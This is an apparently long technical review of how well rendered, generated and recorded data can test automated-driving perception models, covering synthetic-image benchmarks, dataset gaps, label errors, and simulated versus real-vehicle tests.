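| Model | F1, real | F1, generated | Debris found, real | Debris found, generated | False detections per image, real | False detections per image, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 62% | 61% | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 48% | 42% | 1.55 | 2.66 |
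| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 37% | 36% | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 41% | 43% | 1.91 | 10.24 |

The models found almost as much debris in the generated images as in the real ones. Most of the fall in F1 comes from false detections, which rose from 1.91 to 10.24 per image for Rex-Omni. A developer could use these images to estimate roughly how often a model misses debris, but would overestimate the rate of false detections by a factor of 1.7 to 6.6. The study doesn't explain the increase. The generator may have left marks elsewhere in the image that look like debris to a model but not to an annotator.

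Zhi and colleagues randomly resampled both image sets 10,000 times to check whether the four models had kept their order by chance. Gemini came first every time on both sets, but the comparisons among the other three remained unresolved. The study is therefore good evidence that the generated images identify the best of these four models, but weak evidence about the rest of the ranking.

The traffic comparison went wrong in the other direction. All four detectors scored higher on 446 generated images than on 1,610 real ones from the public drone dataset VisDrone. Scores are average precision on a scale of 0 to 100:

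| Detector | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

Faster R-CNN fell from first place on the real images to last on the generated ones, which reversed the order of three of the six pairs of detectors. The detectors are nearly tied on the real images, but RF-DETR leads Faster R-CNN by nearly 13 points on the generated ones, so even a wide margin on generated images doesn't guarantee an advantage on real ones. The generated images show other situations, such as fires, illegal fishing and street vending, and come from a different generator. The difference in content alone might have changed the ranking.

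Zhi and colleagues also compared the generated images with 194 real ones of the same five situations. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real images of illegal parking and in none of the generated ones. Only 1% of the generated objects in the parking scenes were as small as the smallest quarter of real objects by area, and even fewer were in the fishing and water-rescue scenes. Zhi and colleagues don't claim that these differences caused the reversed ranking, but a test on these images would reveal little about how well a model detects distant pedestrians, however realistic each picture looked.

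### Synthetic faces and 24 models

Studies with three or four models can't show how reliably synthetic images rank models in general. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 12 synthetic and 7 real sets of faces. For each synthetic set, the models judged whether the two pictures in a pair showed the same person, across 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs. The researchers compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets rank all models identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

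The two best synthetic sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had an average correlation of 0.87 with the real sets over four error measures. SynMulti-PIE's correlation was 0.03, and ControlFace10k's was −0.52, so models that did better on ControlFace10k tended to do worse on the real sets. Oddly, these two poor sets were designed for testing, while MorphFace and Vec2Face were made for training.

Real test sets also give different results from one another, so the correlation between them is a sensible standard for a synthetic set. At the strictest setting, where a model must not accept any non-matching pair, each real set's average correlation with the others was between 0.58 and 0.78. MorphFace reached 0.79, so for ranking models at this setting it is about as good a guide to a real set as another real set would be.

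The error rates matched much less closely. At the same strict setting, the share of matching pairs that a model wrongly rejected differed by 24 percentage points on average between MorphFace and the real sets, while ordinary accuracy differed by only 3 points.

The high rank correlations may also overstate how well the method works, because the 24 models vary widely in quality and some had trained on faces from generators that also supplied test sets. A picture of a single face is much simpler than a picture of a street, where the number, size and position of objects can all be wrong.

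Measures of image similarity can't replace a comparison with real test sets. A common measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the average and spread of features that a network computes from two sets of images. Lindström and colleagues found that FID tracked well how closely BEVFormer's outputs on real and reconstructed images agreed. Among the face test sets, very high distances identified poor ones, but CemiFace was closer to the real images than Vec2Face and still ranked the models less accurately, with a correlation of 0.65. A developer could use FID to reject a poor test set, but a low distance isn't enough to approve one.

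### Video from driving world models

A driving world model is a generative model that continues a video of a street. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026), a survey, lists generating test data for rare or dangerous conditions as one use of these models. One such model, GAIA-3, can replay a real drive with a different path for the car and adjust the rest of the scene to match.

According to *VehDyn* (2026), researchers first judged these models by image-similarity measures, supplemented by the performance of perception or planning software on nuScenes. *WorldLens* (2025) runs detectors trained on real images on the generated video and treats a lower score as a sign of less realistic video. *InstaDrive* (2026) does a similar check with a generated version of the nuScenes validation set. This can reveal distorted cars, but a detector may also score high because the generator draws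 every car large, clean and well lit. On a generated test set, the detector should do as badly on hard objects as it does in reality.

A separate question is whether generated events occur as often as real ones. For *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 world models the beginnings of 200 real drives and had each model generate 16 continuations per drive. They then measured quantities such as the gap to the vehicle ahead in both the generated and the real continuations. If a model's probabilities are right, the real value is equally likely to take any of the 17 places when ranked with the 16 generated values. It should therefore fall outside the range of the generated values in 2 of 17 cases, or 11.8%.

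The real outcome lay outside the range of the generated continuations in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on which of the 11 models was used. In one example, the vehicle ahead braked in reality but in none of the 16 continuations. Five models also had a systematic bias in the distance to the vehicle ahead. Some made it too large and others too small, so no single correction would fix them all.

The study measured traffic, not perception errors, but its result matters for estimating how often a perception model fails. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in 5% of real situations and 1% of generated ones. A detector that loses track of the vehicle mainly during hard braking would fail almost five times as often in real situations as in generated ones, even if every generated image were perfect.

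### Does the model make the same mistakes?

Equal miss rates don't show that a detector fails on the same objects. If it misses 10 of 100 pedestrians in real images and 10 in their synthetic copies, it may miss a different 10 each time. In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) compare images one by one. They define four kinds of fidelity, each of which requires at least one real image of the same described scene that meets a condition:

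| Kind of fidelity | What must match between the synthetic and the real image |
|---|---|
| Input-value | The pixel values, within a set distance |
| Latent-feature | The values in chosen inner layers of the network, within a set distance |
| Output-value | The model's outputs, within a set distance |
| Safety-aware | The model's output for every object that matters for safety |

A small change in an image can alter what a network detects, so images with similar pixels can still produce different outputs. Safety-aware fidelity requires the outputs to match only where a difference would affect safety. If the car is driving slowly, the model may detect a pedestrian 200 metres away in one image and not the other, but if it misses a pedestrian directly ahead in the real image, it must also miss that pedestrian in the synthetic one.

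The definition is rather generous because it requires only one matching real image. Many photographs could show "a pedestrian ahead in rain", and a detector may fail on one of them for an unusual reason. In practice, Cheng and colleagues compared each synthetic image with the KITTI image they had made it from.

Researchers restyled 90 KITTI images to look like the simulator CARLA, then used a diffusion model to make two more sets, one redrawn from the images' outlines and the other from their depth maps. They counted the large, and therefore presumably close, objects that a detector found in either the original image or its altered version, but not both. After they adjusted contrast, brightness and sharpness to get the best match, Faster R-CNN still found 215 objects in only one version for the CARLA style, 475 for the outline set and 592 for the depth set. They chose the best settings on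 the same 90 images, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. The best settings also differed between detectors, so a team might have to repeat the adjustment after every model update.

Their total combines objects missed only in the real image with objects missed only in the synthetic one. A safety team should count these separately, because the first kind gives false confidence and the second causes false alarms.

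The method also requires control over the scene. Cheng and colleagues used the image generator DALL-E 3 to draw scenes from written descriptions, but they could not reliably set the number or position of the vehicles. They instead had to compare how often the detector missed nearby objects.

### Finding failures, choosing models and estimating rates

Rendered and generated images are useful for finding failures if engineers confirm the failures on real images. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest using simulation to identify difficult conditions and then recording real data in those conditions. This is sensible, but their own simulation of a junction would have led them to record on dry nights, although rain was the harder condition. Engineers should therefore also record in some conditions that the simulation rates as easy.

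Rendered and generated images work best for choosing between models that differ clearly. The larger YOLOv8 beat the smaller one in all nine of the TNO comparisons, on both real and rendered images, but most developers could have predicted that without a simulator. Detectors with different designs are harder to compare, because reconstruction lowered FCOS3D's score by 58% and BEVFormer's by only 24%. A team should first run a few of its candidates on real images as well, to check whether their scores drop by similar amounts on the rendered or generated ones.

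Rendered images can also help compare cameras. For *Digitally Prototype Your Eye Tracker*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the eyes of 195 people and rendered them as planned eye-tracking cameras would see them. They report that changes in blur, noise and brightness affected accuracy about as much as with real data. But they trained a new model on rendered images for each camera, so the result doesn't show that a finished model would perform equally well on real and rendered images.

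None of these studies supports using rendered or generated images alone to estimate how often a model fails. Scores on such images were too low for road debris and too high for drone traffic, so there is no general correction factor. The match was good in Eindhoven by day, where the detector missed 18% of real vehicles and 20% of rendered ones. But that difference of two percentage points is 200 times the permitted miss rate of 1 in 10,000, so even this match is far too imprecise to test the fog claim.

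## What can recorded benchmark datasets show, and where do they fall short?

Public driving datasets come from real cameras and lidars, so they avoid the errors of rendered images. A developer can download them and test a new model within hours. Hoss and colleagues define a car's perception subsystem as the sensors, their mounting positions and the software. But a benchmark dataset can test only the software, because it was recorded with a fixed set of sensors in fixed positions.

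### Where and when teams recorded

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, compared five datasets that combine camera and lidar data. The table gives each dataset's size as the number of front camera images with a matching lidar scan.

| Dataset | Recorded in | Size | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe and surroundings | 14,999 | no | no |
| Lyft Level 5 | Palo Alto | 18,634 | no | no |
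| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | 22,305 | no | yes |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 34,149 | yes | yes |
| Waymo Open | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | 192,484 | yes | yes |

A dataset with a "yes" in the table can still have very little data for that condition. Daylight rain makes up 16% of the nuScenes validation frames, but those frames come from only 24 scenes. BDD100K consists of 100,000 dashcam clips of about 40 seconds each from American roads. Its published labels mark 130 of 69,863 training images as foggy, or about 0.2%. That may be close to how often Americans drive in fog, so a dataset can represent ordinary driving fairly well and still contain too little fog for a test.

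Other datasets consist of difficult images. WildDash gathers dashcam frames from around the world that show hazards such as glare, dirty windscreens and heavy snow, and its second edition has more than 5,000. CODA contains 1,500 scenes selected from existing driving datasets because they show unusual objects, such as a dog or a pushchair on the road. PeSOTIF has 1,126 images in its first release and marks the objects most likely to cause a perception error. These datasets are good for finding failures, but they can't show how often a model fails in operation because their makers chose difficult images.

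### From Germany to America

Wang and colleagues trained the lidar detector PointRCNN on each of the five datasets and tested each trained version on all five. The table shows some of the results, given as average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, for fully visible cars within 30 metres.

| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
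| nuScenes | 13.4 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 21.6 | 85.3 |

The detector trained in Germany finds most American cars, but it scores 11.9 because it draws the boxes in the wrong size. A car counts as found only if the intersection over union of the predicted and labelled boxes is above 0.7. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was then a pickup about 5 metres long, while Germany's was a compact car of about 4 metres. If the detector draws a 4-metre box inside the true 5-metre one, and the box is also 10% too small in both width and height, the intersection over union is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.65, and the pickup counts as missed.

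To check this explanation, Wang and colleagues gave every detected car's box its true size without moving the box. The KITTI detector's score on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1. How much a size error matters depends on the manoeuvre. A box that is a metre too short may be harmless to a car following the pickup, provided the rear bumper is in the right place, but not to a car pulling in ahead of it.

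The sensor in the test data also affects the score. With height ignored in the scoring, the detector trained on nuScenes scored 73.4 on nuScenes itself, 78.8 on Waymo and 89.0 on Lyft. It scored higher on the other two datasets probably because the nuScenes lidar has only 32 beams and records about a tenth as many points per car as Waymo's five lidars. A developer whose vehicle has a similarly sparse lidar would get false confidence from a test on Waymo. The difference grows with distance. With height included and partly hidden cars also counted, the same detector scored 42.8 on nuScenes for cars within 30 metres but only 4.1 for cars 30 to 50 metres away.

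Detectors other than PointRCNN also transfer poorly. *MDT3D* (2023) reports that lidar detectors trained on a single dataset perform poorly on others, and *Domain Generalization of 3D Object Detection by Density-Resampling* (2023) lists lidar type, location and object size among the differences between datasets. *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception* (2026) still treats transfer as a research problem for detectors that combine radar and cameras.

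### The same streets through other cameras

Moving to another dataset changes the streets and the sensors at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a drop in performance. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) changed only the cameras. They rendered the same 115 scenes in the simulator CARLA with each of 14 camera set-ups, including some for a sports car, a fire engine and a lorry. The basic set-up has eight cameras with a 65-degree field of view, and five variants each change one property, for example by moving the cameras or widening their view to 90 degrees. They trained four detectors on one set-up at a time and tested them on the others.

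When the field of view differed from the one in training, three of the four detectors failed almost completely. A detector trained on a mixture of six set-ups, with no more images than a single set-up provides, still scored 38% to 71% lower on three new set-ups than detectors trained on those set-ups. The size of the losses may differ on real roads, because these were small models in a simulator. The best of them averaged only 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with the cameras it was trained with.

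Bader and colleagues also calculated a distance between two set-ups from the number, position, direction and field of view of their cameras. For three of the four detectors, this distance correlated fairly well with the losses on new set-ups (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80). A developer could use it to pick the public dataset whose cameras most resemble its own. For the fourth detector, the correlation was only 0.10, although it rose to 0.59 when the researchers fitted the distance to all four detectors together.

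The study concludes that camera position matters most, but its results support this for only one detector, PETR. For another, BEVDet, leaving out the field of view reduced the correlation from 0.72 to 0.33, whereas leaving out the position raised it only slightly, to 0.74.

A team can avoid the mismatch by retraining its model on the benchmark's own training images. The retrained network has different parameters from the one in the car, so the test compares model designs rather than testing the finished product.

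### Missing and misplaced labels

A test can only count a pedestrian as missed if somebody labelled that pedestrian. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had four well-known datasets relabelled, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Part of this increase comes from regions that the original annotators had marked as "don't care". The original labels left out 961 objects that were at least 40 pixels high and had at least 80% agreement on their class, equal to 2.4% of the original number of labels.

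The new labels changed the scores of six detectors, four of which appear here (average precision, 0 to 100):

| Detector | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, old labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

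Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable. That is fair for the two datasets of everyday photographs, where Grounding DINO leads with both sets of labels, but first place changes on both driving datasets. The change means little on Cityscapes because the leaders are so close, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO moves from far behind to 12 points ahead.

The KITTI reversal probably has more to do with the labelling rule than with mistakes. The first three detectors learned from the old labels, including their omissions, so they tend to miss objects that the new labels include. Grounding DINO searches for objects named in words and had not learned KITTI's labelling conventions. Which detector is better therefore depends on whether the vehicle needs to detect small and half-hidden objects, which the developer has to decide before choosing a benchmark.

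Missing labels can produce both kinds of wrong verdict. If the model detects an unlabelled pedestrian, the test records a false detection. No error is recorded if the model misses the same pedestrian, which is likely to happen often because the small or hidden people whom annotators overlook are also hard for models to detect. A share of 2.4% is 240 times the limit of 1 miss in 10,000, so a perfect score on the old KITTI labels could not support the fog claim, even if KITTI contained fog.

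Software can help find such errors, but less well than earlier tests suggested. Those tests mostly used artificial label errors, on which the software performed well. On the real errors, three specialised methods did worse than sorting a detector's unmatched detections by confidence. At its best setting, this simpler method found 62% of the errors in KITTI, and 57% of its suggestions were correct. On Cityscapes, it found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its suggestions were correct. A person would have to check every suggestion, and many errors would remain.

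Labels can also be in the wrong place. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds for one turn, and a car on a motorway travels 3 metres in that time. If annotators fit the box to points from the end of the turn but the dataset timestamps it at the start, the box is up to 3 metres too far ahead. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) examined ten recordings each from the public datasets Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes and found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place. The error grew with the speed of the labelled vehicle and was no smaller for nearby vehicles.

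Justo Miro and colleagues then added random errors of similar size to the Argoverse 2 test labels. The score of the detector VoxelNeXt fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop about twice as large as its lead of 2.3 points over the older detector FSD. Label errors can thus change a score by more than the difference that decides a ranking. They did not test FSD on the altered labels, and it would probably have lost points too, so the experiment doesn't show that the ranking of these two would change. They measured the errors in the ten fastest Argoverse 2 recordings, so the errors they added may be too large for ordinary traffic.

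### Images the model has already seen

A model may do well on a public test image because the image was in its training data. KITTI has public labels only for its 7,481 training images, which researchers commonly split into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. Anyone who tests a downloaded model on the 3,769 validation images needs to know that its developers kept to this split, because if they trained it on all 7,481, the test partly measures memorization.

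Large pretrained models make this harder to check, because they learn from hundreds of millions of images, many of them from the internet. In 2021, OpenAI searched the training images of its model CLIP for copies of images from 35 public test sets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the copies raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on any set. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers one older model, tested mostly on classifying single photographs. A detector that had trained on the same street images with their labels could gain much more accuracy. Developers of newer models often keep their training images secret, so outsiders can't repeat the search. A team can avoid this uncertainty by testing on its own unpublished recordings.

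Even without copies, researchers may fit their models to a benchmark by keeping whatever improves the score. Ordinary classifiers' results on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 match closely, which suggests that years of competition had done little to distort comparisons between models. The same may not hold for a driving dataset with a few dozen rainy scenes, where chance affects the results more.

### Counting the empty cells

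A developer can compare a dataset with the operational design domain by dividing both into cells. For example, four types of weather, three light levels, five road types and four kinds of road user give 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 240 cells, one of which is "fog, night, country road, cyclist".

Now imagine a dataset of 1,000 recorded scenes, each with one type of weather, one light level and one road type. Suppose that 85% of the scenes are clear, 12% rainy, 2.5% snowy and 0.5% foggy, and that 75% are by day, 5% at dusk and 20% at night, whatever the weather. The expected numbers of scenes, rounded, are:

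| Weather | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 638 | 42 | 170 |
| Rain | 90 | 6 | 24 |
| Snow | 19 | 1 | 5 |
| Fog | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Each entry has 20 cells to fill, one for every combination of road type and road user. A single scene shows only one road type, so it can fill at most four cells, one for each kind of road user. The snowy scene at dusk therefore leaves at least 16 cells empty, and fog leaves at least 40 of its 60 empty. In total, at least 56 of the 240 cells stay empty, even if the scenes are spread perfectly over the road types and each contains all four kinds of road user. Recording more frames per second would not fill any of these cells, because it would not add new scenes.

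A filled cell may still contain almost no evidence. If the model detects the only cyclist in a cell, the upper confidence bound on its miss rate there is still 95%.

### The method from Bosch and Kassel

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (2025), describe how to find such gaps systematically and fill them with synthetic images. They work at Bosch and the University of Kassel. Developers first list the variables of the operational design domain with their permitted values, for example the time of day, the weather and the distance to a pedestrian. Each combination o of these values is a subgroup, like a cell above. The model is acceptable in a subgroup if

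P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

where s is its performance there, τ is the required performance and 1 − α is the required confidence.

If a subgroup fails this condition, the developers have to find out why. Suppose they want 95% confidence that the model detects at least 97% of pedestrians. If it has detected nine out of nine in fog, it may be good enough, but nine are too few to tell. Moustafa and colleagues call this a data gap, and more test images help with it. If the model has detected 80 out of 100, it is clearly too weak. Moustafa and colleagues call this a confirmed performance gap, and the developers need a better model to fix it.

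Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. The method therefore uses n-wise testing, which covers every combination of values for any n variables at least once. For the 240 cells, 20 well-chosen test cases can cover every pair of values, such as fog with night and fog with cyclist. They would miss a failure that occurs only with a cyclist in fog at night, unless that combination is among the 20. Covering all combinations of three values takes at least 80 cases. The developers can save effort by raising n only where a failure would be dangerous.

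They then generate synthetic test images for the selected subgroups, run the model on them and look for weaknesses. When they find one, they generate more images for training, retrain the model and test again. Weighting each subgroup's risk by its frequency on the road helps them decide where to start.

The article proposes a concept and reports no experiments. Its main weakness is that the same process generates both the training and test images. The developers therefore need some real images from the repaired subgroups to check that the improvement is genuine, as was the case with the detectors trained to tolerate rendering errors.

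Augmentation can fill some of these gaps better than others. The 638 clear daytime scenes in the example probably include all five road types, so adding computed fog to them could fill each of the 20 cells for daytime fog with many scenes. Those scenes would lack the changes in traffic and surfaces that real fog brings. Turning day into night is harder because someone has to add the street lamps and headlamps. Pasting can supply missing cyclists. Wang and colleagues changed the size of cars in lidar scans by stretching or shrinking the points together with the boxes. They did this for training, and it raised the KITTI detector's score on Waymo from 11.9 to 53.3. A team could try the same on test data.

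A program can also thin out a dense lidar scan to imitate a cheaper sensor, but it can't restore points that the original sensor never measured. It can't show a street from a new camera position without a 3D scene, or produce a trustworthy example of a road type that nobody recorded. Augmentation doesn't correct labelling errors either. If a team makes ten foggy versions of every labelled KITTI image, the 961 labels that are clearly missing from the originals will be missing from all ten versions too.

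## Do perception failures found in virtual tests recur on a real vehicle?

The comparisons so far have mostly scored models one image at a time. In a vehicle, failing to detect a pedestrian may or may not cause a collision, depending on the situation. To find out whether a failure in a virtual test would recur on the road, researchers have to let the whole system drive both in simulation and on the road.

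### From a missed picture to a collision

Two detectors with the same miss rate can differ greatly in safety. The car from the earlier example drives at 50 kilometres per hour, reacts in one second and needs about 28 metres to stop. If a pedestrian stands in the road 40 metres ahead, the camera would take 86 pictures before the car reached them. Suppose each detector misses the pedestrian in 30 of those pictures. The first never misses more than two in a row, so it detects the pedestrian almost at once and the car stops in time. The second misses the first 30, which delays the car's reaction by a second, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 17 kilometres per hour.

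According to Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, ordinary perception scores leave out four things: timing, whether a misplaced box is too near or too far away, whether the object matters to the car at that moment, and how the driving software responds. For example, if the software stops for anything in the road, it doesn't matter whether the model mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist.

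Small errors can also add up, because the vehicle's movement changes what its camera sees next. Suppose a neural network steers a car directly from camera images and always turns the front wheels 0.1 degrees too far to the left. In a test on a human driver's recording, every image shows the road from where the human drove, so the error stays at 0.1 degrees. If the network instead drives a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase at 50 kilometres per hour and doesn't correct the drift, the car is 6 centimetres off course after one second and a metre off after four. By then it is probably crossing the lane marking, and its camera is viewing the road from an angle that may be missing from the network's training data. A network that errs by 0.1 degrees alternately to the left and right would make errors of the same average size on the recording but stay in its lane.

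### Offline and online tests of steering networks

Offline testing runs a model on fixed inputs. In online testing, the system drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what it sees next. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes itself as the first empirical comparison of the two. It covered two steering networks, and *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) added a third.

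All three networks came from a public competition. They take images from a front camera and return a steering angle. Ul Haq and colleagues described driving situations with 32 attributes, such as road type, speed and weather, and collected results for more than 700 scenarios in about 350 hours of simulation. In the offline tests, one of their measures was the mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/n) · Σ |θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ|

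Here θᵢ is the correct steering angle for image i, θ̂ᵢ is the angle the network predicts, and n is the number of images. In the online tests, the network steered a simulated car and the researchers looked for violations of safety requirements.

Every large offline error led to a severe safety violation online. However, many violations occurred in scenarios where the offline errors were small, because those errors had accumulated. A model could therefore pass offline tests and still commit safety violations online.

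Online tests require a lot of resources, so Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which offline tests could replace them. They found none in which the two kinds of test agreed more than 71% of the time.

Both kinds of test used rendered images, so the comparison shows the effect of feedback but not whether the simulated violations would occur on a road. The results may also differ for a model that detects pedestrians, because feedback can sometimes help it. If the model misses a distant pedestrian, the car drives closer, and the pedestrian becomes larger in the image and easier to detect. Whether the model detects the pedestrian in time depends on the car's speed.

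### One small car, four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulated driving with a real vehicle. They used a Donkey Car, an open-source model car that can drive indoors, and fitted it with a camera and a lidar depth sensor with a range of 5 metres. A motion-capture system tracked the car and the obstacles to within a millimetre. The researchers ran the same driving software in four ways:

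| Test | Vehicle | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Rendered |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Rendered from the real car's tracked position |
| Mixed reality | Real | Live, with rendered obstacles inserted |
| Reality | Real | Live, with real obstacles |

The researchers tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. It was trained on 50 laps recorded in the first of two rooms. The modular system groups lidar points into obstacles, plans a path around them and follows it.

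In the easier scenario, two obstacles stood on straight sections of the track. In the harder one, one obstacle stood in a bend and another just after it. The third scenario used a different room with another track, floor and background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The table gives the number of failed runs:

| System and scenario | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
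|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easier | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, harder | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easier | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulation was misleading in three of the six cases. In the new room, it gave false confidence in the end-to-end system. In the harder scenario, it gave a false alarm about the end-to-end system and false confidence in the modular one. A developer who relied on the simulation of that scenario would have chosen the modular system, although only the end-to-end system completed every real run.

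Using a real vehicle with rendered sensor data corrected most of the errors in how the car moved. The simulated car's left turns had an average radius 0.81 metres tighter than the real car's 1.79 metres, and this difference disappeared with the real vehicle. The end-to-end system still failed every run in the harder scenario, but it stopped failing when it received live images with inserted obstacles, so the failures were probably a false alarm caused by the rendered images. On a scale where 1 means identical, the rendered images of obstacles had a structural similarity of 0.21 to the real ones, compared with 0.93 for the live images with inserted obstacles.

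The false confidence in the new room is harder to explain. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator's unchanging appearance hid how unfamiliar the real room was to the network. They may be right, but that doesn't explain why the network worked on rendered images there after failing on them in the room where it was trained.

Mixed reality produced the same failure counts as reality in all six cases. The modular system hit inserted obstacles at the same place as real ones, but left the lane at slightly different points. On average, it completed 75% of the harder track in mixed reality and 62% in reality. In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, it hit a different obstacle.

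These samples are very small. With 4 failures in 8 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 16% to 84%, so the true rates in mixed reality and reality could differ widely despite the identical counts. The difference between 0 of 8 failures in simulation and 4 of 8 in reality isn't conclusive either. If both tests had the same failure rate, four failures in 16 runs would all occur in the same test about once in 13 experiments. The difference between 5 of 5 and 0 of 5 is much stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce a split that extreme only once in 126 experiments. But these calculations assume that the runs are independent, and they may not be, because all the runs in a scenario used the same track with the obstacles in the same places.

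### Tracing the failures to perception

To find out why the modular system failed in the harder scenario, the researchers bypassed its perception by giving the planner the obstacles' true positions, then repeated the runs in simulation and reality.

| Obstacle positions | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality | Largest gap between the paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the lidar | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1.37 m |
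| True positions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.25 m |

(The last column gives the Fréchet distance, averaged over the runs. It is the largest gap that remains between two paths when a point moves forward along each of them in a way that keeps the points as close together as possible.)

When the planner had the correct positions, the real failures disappeared and the simulated car took nearly the same path as the real one. The failures therefore came from perception, which detected some obstacles too late. They had not appeared in simulation because the simulated lidar data were too clean. Other teams could use the same method, since a failure that disappears when the planner has the correct positions depends on a perception error. However, a more cautious planner might have coped with the late detections.

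The method doesn't work for the end-to-end system, because that network has no separate list of obstacles to replace. The modular system has such a list, but it finds obstacles by grouping lidar points with a fixed rule, so neither system contains a learned model that reports objects. The experiment is good evidence that errors in sensor simulation can change whether a vehicle crashes, but it can't show how often they would affect a learned pedestrian detector.

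### Augmenting live sensor data

Mixed reality is a form of augmentation applied to live data while the vehicle drives. For the camera, the program lays the rendered obstacle over the live image, using a mask to keep the rest of the picture visible. For the lidar, it compares the real and rendered distances at each pixel and keeps the shorter one, so that the nearer object hides the one behind it. The camera method doesn't compare distances, so it could draw a pedestrian in front of a parked car that should hide them, unless the program knows where the car is.

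The obstacle must also appear in the right position. Lambertenghi and colleagues compared boxes around real and inserted obstacles using intersection over union, which was 0.90 for a single obstacle 1.2 metres ahead but 0.29 for two obstacles side by side at 1.6 metres. They attribute poor matches near the edge of the image to lens distortion and imperfect calibration. The average error for lidar obstacles was at most 14 centimetres.

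Unlike an altered recording, live augmentation lets the vehicle respond to inserted objects. It also keeps the real light, surfaces and sensor noise. To test the fog claim, a team could drive through real fog and insert rendered pedestrians, so nobody has to stand in the road. But the team would still have to find fog, and the program would have to fade a pedestrian at 40 metres as much as the real fog would, in both the camera and lidar data. The experiment doesn't show whether this would work, because it used stationary obstacles in clear indoor air.

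Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest finding critical cases in simulation and replaying them with a real vehicle in one of the two mixed set-ups. In their own experiment, a mixed-reality replay would have shown that the simulation gave a false alarm about the end-to-end system. But the modular system never failed in simulation, so they would have had no failures to replay and would have missed its real weakness. A team should therefore also replay some cases that the system passed in simulation.

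The experiment used a model car, two indoor tracks and a simulator whose graphics were not fully photorealistic. The researchers expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, though these problems may be larger or smaller. Better rendering might have prevented some of the disagreements.

### Simulating the errors instead of the images

The planner in a simulation needs a list of objects, so a developer can add typical errors to the true list and skip the images altogether. Piazzoni and colleagues call a program that does this a perception error model (PEM). If W is the list of real objects, S the sensors, P the perception software and E the errors, then

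PEM(W) ≈ P(S(W)) = W + E

To build one, they replayed the 1,000 scenes of nuScenes through the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and compared the output with the labels, which nuScenes provides twice per second. They divided the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and rings 10 metres deep, and distinguished four levels of visibility for partly hidden objects. For each combination of sector, ring and visibility level, they estimated how often the software detects an object it had missed, how often it loses one it had detected, and how far off its estimates of object positions are.

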